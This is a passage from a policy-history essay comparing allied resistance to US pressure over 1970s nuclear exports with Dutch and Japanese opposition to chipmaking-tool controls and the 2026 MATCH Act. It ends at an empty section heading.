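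American politicians had complained just as loudly. In 1975 Senator John Pastore said the deal would make a "mockery of the Monroe Doctrine", the old American policy of keeping outside powers out of Latin America. He was outraged that West Germany, "of all countries in the world", was responsible.

West German officials also said that Gerald Ford had tacitly accepted the deal, and complained that Carter was reopening it. Hilfrich thinks they partly misread or misrepresented the record. Hermes later claimed that he knew of no official American criticism while Ford was president, although the head of the American arms control agency had asked for a delay. Hilfrich calls the claim disingenuous. But the story spread in Bonn and made Carter look unreasonable for objecting at all.

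### The CIA's forecast

The CIA's memorandum of 4 April 1977 ranked the dispute among the most divisive in the alliance since the war. West German officials saw the American request as the latest of many burdens and as a test of how Washington meant to treat its strongest ally. They were puzzled that Carter wanted West Germany to play a larger role in the world and also to give up its biggest postwar commercial venture.

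The analysts considered three outcomes. If Brazil gave up the sensitive plants, they expected little economic harm but some bitterness in political and business circles. They thought Bonn would then be less willing to help pay for American projects, such as a NATO fleet of radar aircraft.

The CIA expected many West Germans to be "extremely bitter" if Schmidt gave way while Brazil was still insisting on the contract. Younger leaders, who felt less dependent on the United States than their elders did, would feel humiliated. If Brazil then cancelled the reactors as well, the CIA could not rule out that the government would fall, because six defections would give the opposition a majority. It also expected the public to sympathize with Schmidt if people believed that Washington had threatened West Germany's security. An open threat might therefore have made it easier for him to yield, while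 making voters angrier with the United States.

In the last scenario, Schmidt defied Washington and Carter let him. The CIA thought this success would make most West Germans nervous, and that Bonn would probably not deliberately withhold cooperation on other issues.

Events came closest to this last scenario, and the forecast for it was fairly good. In December 1978 West Germany joined the other NATO members paying for the radar aircraft, and it later hosted their main base. A year later, Schmidt backed the plan to station new American missiles in Europe. The forecast of deep bitterness depended on a surrender that never happened, so it remains untested.

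### Why Paris was calmer

France agreed with West Germany on the principle. At the London summit of May 1977, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing insisted that discussion of reprocessing should start from energy needs, "not the Non-Proliferation Treaty". Hilfrich notes that European governments had the 1973 oil crisis in mind, while the Americans were thinking of India's nuclear test.

But Giscard had announced his policy a month before Carter took office, so he had no ultimatum to defy. Henry Kissinger came close to delivering one on his well-publicised trip of August 1976, but he put most of the pressure on Pakistan.

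France also had less to lose and was asking Washington for favours at the time. It stood to gain from West Germany's trouble, too. The CIA noted that many West Germans were watching for signs that French companies would take the reactor order. Giscard's loudest critics were the Gaullists, who criticised him as much as Washington.

But France, not West Germany, later broke a signed contract, so the allies' anger is a poor measure of how much they gave up.

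### Early complaints about the chip-tool limits

The first Dutch complaints were also about trade. In December 2022 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told the newspaper *NRC* that his company had already sacrificed enough by not selling EUV machines to China. He said China provided about 15% of ASML's sales but 25% or more of American toolmakers'. In mid-January 2023, trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said on television that Washington could not expect the Netherlands to sign on the dotted line after two years of pressure. Less than two weeks later, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States reached their understanding.

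ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in early September 2024 that it was getting harder to argue that the restrictions were about national security. Two days later the Dutch government extended its export licensing to two older models of ASML's immersion lithography machines. ASML had some reason to welcome the change, since it would now deal with The Hague instead of Washington.

Japanese companies seem to have worried more about China's reaction than about American motives. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Toyota had privately warned officials in Tokyo that Beijing might cut off minerals needed for cars if Japan tightened its controls again. The export advisers at CISTEC had complained in 2023, but about their own ministry's explanation, not about the United States.

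### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would write into law much of what the United States has so far done by regulation, and extend it. The House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), is a draft dated 27 March. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill on 2 April.

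The draft combines two kinds of restriction. One bans particular tools throughout China, as well as in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It covers all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", meaning however precisely they align one pattern on another. This wording would rule out an exemption like the one the Dutch gave older models in 2023. The ban also covers tools for depositing cobalt, for making vertical connections through a chip, and for cryogenic etching, which is done at very low temperatures.

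The other restriction bans almost everything for factories in China that make advanced chips, and for any site that has ever belonged to Huawei, a Chinese toolmaker, or the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT or YMTC. Both restrictions exempt factories that foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix already own in China.

Both also cover servicing, which the draft defines broadly to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. A firm would have to apply for a licence, and officials would have a policy of refusing it.

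American officials would first try to persuade the allies to adopt these rules themselves. The deadlines all run from the day the bill becomes law:

- By day 60, officials list the tools and factories.
- By day 90, they tell Congress which allies have not acted, and what incentives might persuade them.
- By day 150, they either certify that every ally has equivalent controls or name those that do not.
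- They can extend the last deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is already taking steps they can verify.

If an ally missed the deadline, Washington would claim jurisdiction over any of the ally's tools that contained even one American component or one chip made with American equipment. Washington could also restrict how the ally's firms used American parts, for example by requiring ASML to promise not to put its San Diego light sources into machines for China. American officials could lift the controls once the ally had adopted its own, but would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its controls. The act would expire after five years.

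The Commerce Department can now bargain over the exemption it gives Dutch and Japanese firms. The House draft would leave much less room for this, because officials could not accept partial controls. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* identifies the Netherlands and Japan as the main countries the department would have to persuade.

The companion bill in the US Senate is *S. 4281* (2026). The anonymous explainer *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines* gives the committee vote and the count of Chinese firms in the table.

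| | House bill (H.R. 8170) | Senate bill (S. 4281) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2 April 2026 | 13 April 2026 |
| Lead sponsor | Michael Baumgartner, Republican | Pete Ricketts, Republican |
| Committee | Foreign Affairs, which approved it 36–8 | Banking, Housing and Urban Affairs |
| Chinese firms named | 15 | 5 |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days |

The difference in the number of firms may not matter much. The House draft names all 15 in an opening statement that has no legal force. Five are chipmakers that the binding part also covers, and most of the others are toolmakers that it would cover anyway.

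### The sponsors' case

Ricketts argues that existing controls are a "patchwork" aimed at individual companies, which Beijing gets round by using front companies, so he wants limits for the whole country (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). He also argues that American restrictions are stricter than the allies', which "puts American companies last". The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, joined him in introducing the MATCH Act. According to the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the bill would stop adversaries from buying essential tools that they can't build themselves, whether from American or allied firms.

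The charge that allied firms sell what American firms may not is fair for deposition and etching tools, where Tokyo Electron has American competitors, if Japan's rules are looser than America's. It is much weaker for lithography, where ASML has no American competitor. American toolmakers also still sell heavily in China. According to the anonymous explainer, the three largest had about $19 billion in Chinese revenue in 2025, well above ASML's. The bill would threaten some of that revenue too, which doesn't fit well with a purely commercial motive.

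FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, makes the security case for the ban on servicing and says the ban could make Huawei's existing DUV machines obsolete within a few years. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that without these tools China couldn't make its own chips and probably wouldn't be able to for years.

ASML calls the bill a terrible idea and expects it to speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Taiwanese trade paper *Digitimes*. Mast and ASML could both be right, since a ban might hurt Chinese chipmakers for several years and then help Chinese toolmakers.

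### Where the bill stands

The sponsors want to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July, the Senate expected to include it along with two bills on AI chips, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026). The White House still opposed all three bills in August, Semafor reported, and three conservative groups wrote to House leaders to demand their passage. One of the groups, American Compass, notes that the House committee approved the two AI chip bills by 42–2 and 42–0. Eight members opposed the MATCH Act, more than opposed either of the others, but it still passed by a wide margin.

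On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. Congress was then expected to publish the defence bill within days. Both chambers still have to pass it, and Donald Trump has to sign it.

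Faisal also reports that negotiators softened the rules on servicing, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban. How much this helps depends on how often officials grant permission. The March draft also required a licence for servicing, and the policy of refusing licences turned that requirement into a ban.

### The Dutch campaign

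By late June 2026, Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice in a short time to discuss the bill. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma as mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart.

The government hardened its public language in November. It formally rejected the bill, citing Dutch sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It also told *Politico* that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

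On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands would "not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. His main priority was to get the bill out of the defence act, because its inclusion there made it much more likely to pass soon, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026, *Roundup*).

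Members of parliament went further than the government in some ways. Ten of them proposed a motion calling for the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. Parliament then wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)).

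In late November, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). He called it "extremely unwise" around the time of a technology summit in Paris on 2 December. By 5 December he had also announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

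The Dutch also sought and found European support. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes him approvingly. President Emmanuel Macron of France appeared beside Jetten in Paris. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026) links to the outlet's own report that Brussels was already considering retaliation.

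The EU has two obvious tools for resisting American pressure. Its 2023 anti-coercion law allows tariffs and other trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy. An older law, the blocking statute, can forbid European firms to comply with foreign laws that the EU has listed. If the EU listed the American export controls, ASML would break European law by obeying them and risk losing American parts if it didn't.

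Dutch ministers have argued far more about who should decide on export controls than about what China deserves. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions. In 1977, by contrast, Genscher and Hermes argued that the buyers were victims of discrimination. The Dutch position is easier to defend to other allies because it doesn't require them to sympathise with China.

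### Japan's quieter position

Japan has as much reason to object as the Netherlands. The bill would restrict sales and servicing by Tokyo Electron, which is challenging Lam Research in fields including cryogenic etching. Accounts of the Dutch campaign mention France and the European Commission as supporters but not Japan, and any protest from Tokyo has been quiet.

Japan's silence doesn't prove that it consents to the American demands. Japanese officials denied in 2023 that they were following Washington, so a public fight over those demands would be awkward for them. Relations with China have also been bad since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, so the government has less reason to quarrel publicly with its main military ally about selling machines to China. Japan may also find it easier than the Netherlands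 to meet the deadline, because its 2023 list already covered many kinds of tool, though it could still grant licences that the bill would require it to refuse.

### Loss, publicity or jurisdiction?

The allies might resent U.S. pressure more when they stand to lose more sales, when the dispute is public, or when Washington claims legal power over their firms. The table compares these explanations with six episodes, using the earlier estimates of lost sales.

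| Episode | Sales at stake, as a share of exports | Public quarrel | American claim to jurisdiction | Ally's protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn, 1975 | 0.3% | Mostly in Congress | None | Mild |
| Paris, 1976 | Under 0.1% | Little | None | Mild |
| Bonn, 1977 | 0.3% | Yes | None | Strong |
| The Hague, 2019 | Almost none | No | None | None in public |
| The Hague, 2023–24 | About 0.2% | Some | Two ASML models | Mild |
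| The Hague, 2026 | Up to 0.9% | Yes | All immersion machines | Strong |

Lost sales alone can't explain the allies' resentment, because the contract was worth the same in 1975 and 1977, but Bonn was far angrier in 1977. U.S. claims of jurisdiction can't fully explain it either. Washington claimed none over West German reactors in 1977, and the Dutch response was mild when it claimed control over two ASML models in October 2023. Washington also had a legal veto over the compressors from West Berlin, and used it quietly enough to avoid an outcry.

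Publicity could explain the resentment in all six episodes, but angry ministers also create publicity. All three causes are present in 2026, so nobody can tell how much each contributes. The causes are also connected, since the form of American pressure affects how public it is. American officials could show Mark Rutte a classified report in 2019 and keep the argument private, but Congress has to act in public to claim jurisdiction over ASML's machines by statute.

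In the two angriest episodes, the ally also thought it had already settled the matter. Bonn believed, or said it believed, that Ford had accepted the Brazilian deal. The Hague had extended its controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025 and had received an American exemption. The Dutch have better grounds for resentment because, unlike West Germany, they had changed their policy in return.

Resentment has changed allies' statements more than their exports. The clearest exception is Schmidt's decision in March 1977 to send Brazil the blueprints, but less than three months later he stopped offering reprocessing plants to new customers. Schreinemacher's refusal to accept American terms lasted less than two weeks. There is no sign that the Dutch have loosened any existing control in protest at the MATCH Act.

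Allied anger may have had more effect in Washington. Carter became friendlier after Schmidt defied him, and congressional negotiators have now softened the rules on servicing, though ASML and its American suppliers also had reasons to ask for that change.

If the bill becomes law in December, the Dutch will have until about May 2027 to adopt matching controls, or until about August with the extension. To keep control of their own licensing, they would have to ban machines that they have spent months telling Congress they should be free to sell.

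## How long each arrangement held

A promise not to sell something can stay in force for decades and still fail, because the exporter may ignore it or never update it, or the buyer may get the technology somewhere else. Judging how long each arrangement held therefore means checking whether the promise stayed in force, whether the exporter kept it, whether it widened, and whether the buyer got the technology anyway.

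Any verdict on Dutch and Japanese licensing of chipmaking tools is provisional, because the licensing has a record of just over three years, compared with almost fifty for the nuclear policies.

### What became of the exempted contracts

The contracts that France and West Germany exempted produced much less than Washington had feared. Brazil got one working reactor, Angra 2, which started up 25 years after the agreement. A second, Angra 3, is still unfinished. Engineers built a first set of jet nozzles for enriching uranium at Resende, but it never operated commercially, and nobody built the reprocessing plant. Brazil's debt crisis of the 1980s probably did more to stop the programme than diplomacy did, because the government could no longer pay for the reactors that the enrichment and reprocessing plants were supposed to serve.

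Accounts differ on when France told Pakistan that it would not get its plant. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a history based on British archives, dates the message to March 1977. Other accounts say the French foreign ministry decided only that October. The public learned of the cancellation in August 1978. Both accounts could be right if Paris gave a private warning in March and then looked for a gentler way to withdraw. That would fit its offer of a modified process, and a British note from January 1977 that the French had already gone as far as they could to signal their willingness to cancel.

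West Germany never exported another reprocessing plant, and it had little to offer after 1989, when its industry abandoned the large one it was building at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. In 1987, however, the French engineering firm SGN, which had held the Pakistani contract, agreed to supply the main technology for a big reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. Read strictly, the French policy of December 1976 therefore lasted less than eleven years. But Japan already had a smaller French-designed plant and accepted full-scope safeguards, so the sale did not give a new country the ability to separate plutonium.

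### The suppliers stop meeting

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had drawn up the common guidelines, soon stopped meeting. Stewart dates its last full meeting to 20 and 21 September 1977. The National Security Archive says the meetings ended in 1978, perhaps because a working group met once more that year.

West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all wanted to keep meeting. France did not see what another meeting could achieve, and warned that developing countries would think the suppliers were ganging up on them again. The members also could not agree on full-scope safeguards, which France still refused to require.

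Jimmy Carter's administration chose not to press the issue of full-scope safeguards. It cared most about reprocessing, and hoped an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle would persuade other countries that they could do without reprocessing. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had in effect put off the question of full-scope safeguards. By the early 1980s the study had shown that there was no technical fix for proliferation.

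The guidelines stayed in effect despite all this because each government had always applied them through its own policy. But the suppliers no longer had a place to discuss new problems, and Pakistan had already found a way around the rules.

### Pakistan buys the parts

A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. He passed Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1974 and returned home in 1975. Pakistan bought components rather than trying to buy a complete enrichment plant, so no government had to approve the sale of one. Many of the components were ordinary industrial goods that no supplier controlled.

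One example was the inverter, a device that changes the frequency of electric current. Factories and lifts use inverters, but a centrifuge needs one that runs at an unusually high frequency. British officials knew by 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, but they did not decide to control exports of them until the autumn of 1978, the same year that Pakistan had working centrifuges. Edmund Dell, the trade secretary, agreed to the controls reluctantly because he worried about the effect on non-nuclear trade.

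Britain then asked other countries to follow, starting with the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, and then turning to countries that might be able to make inverters. It left out the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Moscow would use the matter to draw Pakistan closer. The United States was making its own protests, but these focused on reprocessing, which was no longer Pakistan's main route to a bomb.

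Stewart argues that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have become the main forum for controlling such goods. Continued meetings might have helped, but less than he suggests. The Soviet Union was a founding member, so Britain would have had to discuss Pakistan in front of the government it least wanted to involve. Every other member government would also have had Dell's worries about trade.

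West German firms were among the most useful suppliers to buyers like Pakistan. Albrecht Migule, a businessman from Freiburg, sold Pakistan a plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges enrich, and a court gave him a suspended sentence in 1985. Alfred Hempel, a trader in Düsseldorf, moved heavy water from Norway, the Soviet Union and China to India. In the late 1980s, former employees of MAN, which had made centrifuges for Urenco, sold centrifuge drawings to Iraq.

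None of these sales broke the promise of June 1977, which covered government approval of reprocessing sales. Bonn kept its promise about whole plants, but German companies helped several countries build their own. These companies either evaded government approval or did not need it.

### Brazil builds its own

Brazil's navy began a secret centrifuge programme in 1979, separate from the work with West Germany and outside IAEA inspection. President José Sarney announced in September 1987 that the country had learned to enrich uranium. The "parallel programme" also included army and air force projects, and the air force had drilled a deep shaft that could have served for a nuclear test. President Fernando Collor closed the shaft in 1990. Brazil and Argentina then opened their facilities to each other's inspectors and to the IAEA, and Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998. Centrifuges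 designed by the navy now enrich uranium for reactor fuel at Resende.

Brazil built the centrifuges that a British and Dutch veto had stopped it from buying from West Germany, but it might have built them even without the veto. A West German plant would have come with inspectors, and Brazil's officers wanted a plant that nobody inspected. The sale would also have brought in people who knew how to run a centrifuge plant, which might have helped Brazil build its own faster.

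Four countries had wanted reprocessing plants from France or West Germany in the 1970s. The table shows what they ended up with.

| Buyer | Did it get the reprocessing plant? | Did it learn to enrich uranium? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | Yes, with its own centrifuges |
| Pakistan | Not from France; it separated plutonium in quantity only from about 2000 | Yes, with centrifuges based on Urenco's designs |
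| South Korea | No | Only in laboratory experiments |
| Iran | No | Yes, with centrifuges bought through Khan's network |

Supplier restraint worked very well for the plants it covered. Pakistan is the clearest case, because it had highly enriched uranium for weapons by the mid-1980s but needed about fifteen years longer to get weapons plutonium. In three cases out of four, however, buyers still became able to produce some kind of bomb material. The French and German announcements had not mentioned enrichment, and the centrifuge was the easier machine to copy in secret.

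### Stricter conditions, and an exception for India

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which had relied heavily on imported dual-use equipment. The suppliers' group met in The Hague in March 1991, for the first time in fourteen years. In Warsaw in April 1992, its members agreed to control dual-use goods, share information about sales they had refused, and require full-scope safeguards for significant new exports to countries without nuclear weapons.

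France had blocked the requirement for full-scope safeguards throughout the 1970s. It decided in 1991 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by then the United States and Germany already required these safeguards under their own policies. The rule had taken about seventeen years to go from a Canadian proposal to a common policy. It again did not apply to existing contracts, though the members expected governments to bring these into line as soon as possible.

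The exemption for existing contracts caused trouble for years. Russia cited a 1988 agreement when it built reactors in India, and China said that two reactors it sold to Pakistan around 2010 were covered by an agreement made before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In the 1970s an existing contract meant a signed order for particular plants, but by 2010 a government could stretch the exemption to cover reactors that nobody had ordered when the rule took effect.

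Until 2011, the members could agree only to use "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. That year they agreed that a buyer of either technology should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept tougher inspections. Brazil and Argentina did not want to accept the IAEA's newest inspection agreement, so the members let a regional arrangement like theirs count instead.

The biggest step back came in September 2008, when the group exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. India had not joined the treaty and had tested more bombs in 1998. It promised to separate its civilian and military reactors, put the civilian ones under inspection and continue its moratorium on testing. The United States, which had organised the group because of India's first test, asked for the exemption and pressed doubtful members such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand to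 accept it. The National Security Archive says the decision still "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

### Fewer reactors to sell

Nuclear suppliers may have maintained their restraint because they had so little to gain by ending it. Construction began on more than 40 power reactors worldwide in 1976, but on only about three a year in the 1990s. American utilities placed no new orders for three decades after 1978 and cancelled dozens of earlier ones. With so few reactors being sold, suppliers had little opportunity to offer reprocessing plants as an incentive to buy them. The price of uranium also fell by more than half between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s, leaving much less reason to recycle fuel.

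This explains a good deal, but it leaves out the buyers who did not care about the price of uranium. Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran all wanted sensitive technology in the 1980s or 1990s, and some would have paid far more than a plant was worth commercially. In 1995 Russia's atomic energy ministry discussed selling Iran a centrifuge plant, and President Boris Yeltsin dropped the idea after the United States objected. Suppliers could still be tempted to sell, but by fewer buyers, and those buyers worried everybody.

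The revival of interest in nuclear power in the 2000s is a better test of whether suppliers' restraint depended on weak demand. Russia, France and South Korea again competed for reactor orders, in countries from Turkey to the United Arab Emirates, but none offered an enrichment or reprocessing plant to a country that lacked the technology in order to win a sale. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened their rule on such transfers in 2011.

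But when the suppliers made the exception for India, they also relaxed the rule that had kept them out of a large reactor market, where American, French and Russian companies all expected orders. So the collapse of the reactor business probably protected the conditions on reactor sales more than it protected the limits on sensitive plants.

### How the chip-tool limits widened

Weak demand has not helped sustain the chip-tool limits. Chinese chipmakers wanted more machines each year from 2022 to 2024, and the supplier countries tightened their rules while sales were growing.

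In lithography, the restrictions of 2019 and September 2023 each lowered the limit to a less advanced machine. The next two restrictions left the NXT:1980i as the best machine available but changed the conditions for buying it.

| When | What became restricted | Best ASML machine left for Chinese factories |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EUV machines | The newest immersion DUV machines |
| September 2023 | Immersion machines that align patterns to within 1.5 nanometres | NXT:1980i |
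| October 2023 | Under American rules, machines that align to within 2.4 nanometres, if they go to advanced factories | NXT:1980i, for less advanced factories |
| September 2024 | The same older models, now under Dutch licensing | NXT:1980i with a licence |
| 2026 (proposed) | All immersion machines, under the MATCH Act | Dry DUV machines |

In late 2023, the Dutch government also partly revoked a licence for two DUV models bound for China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). No nuclear supplier moved so quickly against exports it had approved. France needed more than a year of diplomacy to get out of one contract, and West Germany never tried.

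The Dutch government expanded its list again in April 2025, adding some measuring and inspection tools. In 2024, Japan added a type of electron microscope used to study chips, and it added more technologies in 2025. Neither government has removed a tool from its list.

It is harder to establish whether the allied governments have kept their promises, because they do not publish how they decide each licence application. If officials in The Hague or Tokyo approved nearly every application, the limits would still be in force but would achieve very little. The clearest proven breach so far involves an American firm, Applied Materials, which agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over tools it had sent to SMIC through South Korea without the required licences.

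### Older machines, spare parts and service

Most of the chipmaking tools that have reached China were sold there legally. The House Select Committee on China calculated that Chinese customers bought $38 billion of tools from the five biggest American, Dutch and Japanese makers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

A rule that restricts tool sales to a particular factory is easy to get round if an unrestricted factory is next door. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC had joined two Shanghai plants with a bridge that carries wafers between them. The restricted plant made advanced chips, while the other could still buy tools for less advanced ones. An exporter could deliver a tool to the unrestricted plant in good faith, and it could still be used to process wafers for the restricted one.

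Spare parts are a second gap. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Chinese factories were improving their older ASML machines with second-hand stages, lenses and sensors. The stage moves the wafer under the lens, so a better one can improve alignment, which the Dutch and American limits use as their dividing line. A machine exported legally from the Netherlands could then do work that its export licence was meant to prevent. Pakistan used a similar gap when it bought inverters, which no list covered.

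Servicing, which the MATCH Act would restrict, is probably the easiest gap for suppliers to close, because ASML's engineers know the machines best. Nuclear suppliers had less of this power because a country with a working centrifuge hall mostly maintained it itself.

### Did an EUV machine reach China?

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's senior executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any component or equipment specially designed for one.

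Gore-Langton notes that nobody has published evidence for the claim. The Commerce Department did not respond when Bloomberg asked for proof. Senior officials said anonymously that they had signs of bad faith at ASML, including exports of EUV-related equipment, but would not describe the evidence because it was sensitive. ASML denies those exports too.

The practical case against the allegation is strong. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and is roughly the size of a school bus. ASML builds few of them, and each needs constant servicing. A thief would have to move one without the owner noticing, install it, and run it without help from ASML, the only company that knows how. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes scepticism and even ridicule among people who follow the industry.

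A few parts or engineers would be much easier to move than a whole machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML equipment. American officials may have been referring to something like this. If so, China has an incomplete machine of its own, and ASML's denial could still be true. Khan's career is a warning because Pakistan obtained centrifuge technology through him even though Urenco never sold it a centrifuge.

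The allegation looked political to many Dutch observers because their government was lobbying against the MATCH Act that same month. The two governments still worked together. Four days after the denial, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

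### China's own lithography machines

China began mass-producing immersion DUV machines in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company that has no website. Aishengna has absorbed teams from the toolmaker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a Huawei-backed firm. Two state shareholders set up Aishengna with seven billion yuan in August 2023, weeks before Dutch licensing began.

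The company plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC. Reuters reported that the 2026 machines were due for delivery later that year. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had already arrived and that chipmakers were testing them. Either way, the machines were still unproven in volume production. Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

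This is faster than some people expected. In June the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, forecast that China would have immersion lithography on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five test machines do not refute that forecast, but 20 working ones in 2027 would make it look very slow. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) uses ASML's output of about 130 machines a year as a comparison.

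By a rough estimate, each Chinese machine might add capacity for about 840 advanced wafers a month if it is half as productive as an ASML machine. This assumes that an advanced chip has 20 fine layers and that each layer needs four passes through an immersion machine, so every wafer needs 80 exposures. An ASML machine that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs three-quarters of the time makes about 135,000 exposures a month, enough for nearly 1,700 finished wafers.

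| Machines | Advanced wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 5 Chinese machines | About 4,200 |
| 25 Chinese machines | About 21,000 |
| 60 ASML immersion machines | About 101,000 |

If ASML sells China 60 immersion machines a year, as assumed earlier, China's entire output for 2026 and 2027 would do about a fifth of the work of one year's imports. That also assumes the Chinese machines are accurate enough for four passes. China is more likely to use its first domestic machines for simpler chips, which would free its ASML machines for advanced ones.

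EUV is much further away. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source, which it says has 90% Chinese components and will be on sale in three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul thinks such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

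The prototype light source produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's current machines use around 500 watts to print about 200 wafers an hour, so 15 watts would print six wafers an hour if everything else were equal. ASML had reached about 15 watts in the early 2010s, and chipmakers did not use its machines for mass production until 2019. A follower can go faster because it knows that EUV works and roughly how to build it. But the light source is only one part of the machine, and a follower also needs the mirrors.

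### What Chinese factories make with immersion DUV

SMIC has meanwhile made denser chips with the machines it already has. In December 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that the SMIC-made processor in a new Huawei phone was denser than SMIC's 7-nanometre chips of 2023, but less dense than the 5-nanometre chips that TSMC of Taiwan has sold since 2020. SMIC has no EUV machine, so it must have made the processor using immersion DUV and many passes.

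The American rules of October 2022 were meant to hold SMIC below the 14-nanometre level, but it partly got the technology anyway. The controls seem to have done more to limit the number of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. He had a reason to make the controls look effective, but extra manufacturing passes do slow a factory down and spoil more chips. According to Liu, Chinese companies are also trying to get around the bottleneck by packaging several chips together and improving whole systems.

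### Why the chip-tool line has to keep moving

A reprocessing plant does the same thing today as it did in 1976, so a government's decision not to export such plants can go unrevised for decades without becoming less effective.

One way limits on chipmaking tools go out of date is that factories learn to do more with the tools they are allowed to buy. Immersion DUV prints lines with a half-pitch of about 38 nanometres in one pass, but two well-aligned passes can bring that down to 19. A factory can therefore make better chips with the same machine, under the same rule. When officials set the limit at 1.5 nanometres of alignment in 2023, they were in effect guessing how good Chinese engineers would become with a machine just outside it.

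If the aim is to preserve a lead, a fixed limit becomes stricter as chipmakers such as TSMC advance and China stays put. A tool that seemed dangerous in 2023 may make chips that are ordinary by 2033, and suppliers will then want to sell it. CoCom had this problem with computers, and its members argued for decades about which old models to release.

The allies have to agree again every year or two, and each round could lead to a new dispute. France and West Germany each had to make one difficult announcement, while the Dutch have had to make four since 2023, counting the revoked licence, and may soon have to make a fifth.

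The ban on one type of nuclear plant needed no revision, but the controls on parts did, as Britain learned from the sale of inverters and other countries learned from Iraq. A limit on chipmaking tools is more like the controls on parts, which needed regular meetings and shared information to work but had neither for fourteen years.

### Both arrangements at 39 months

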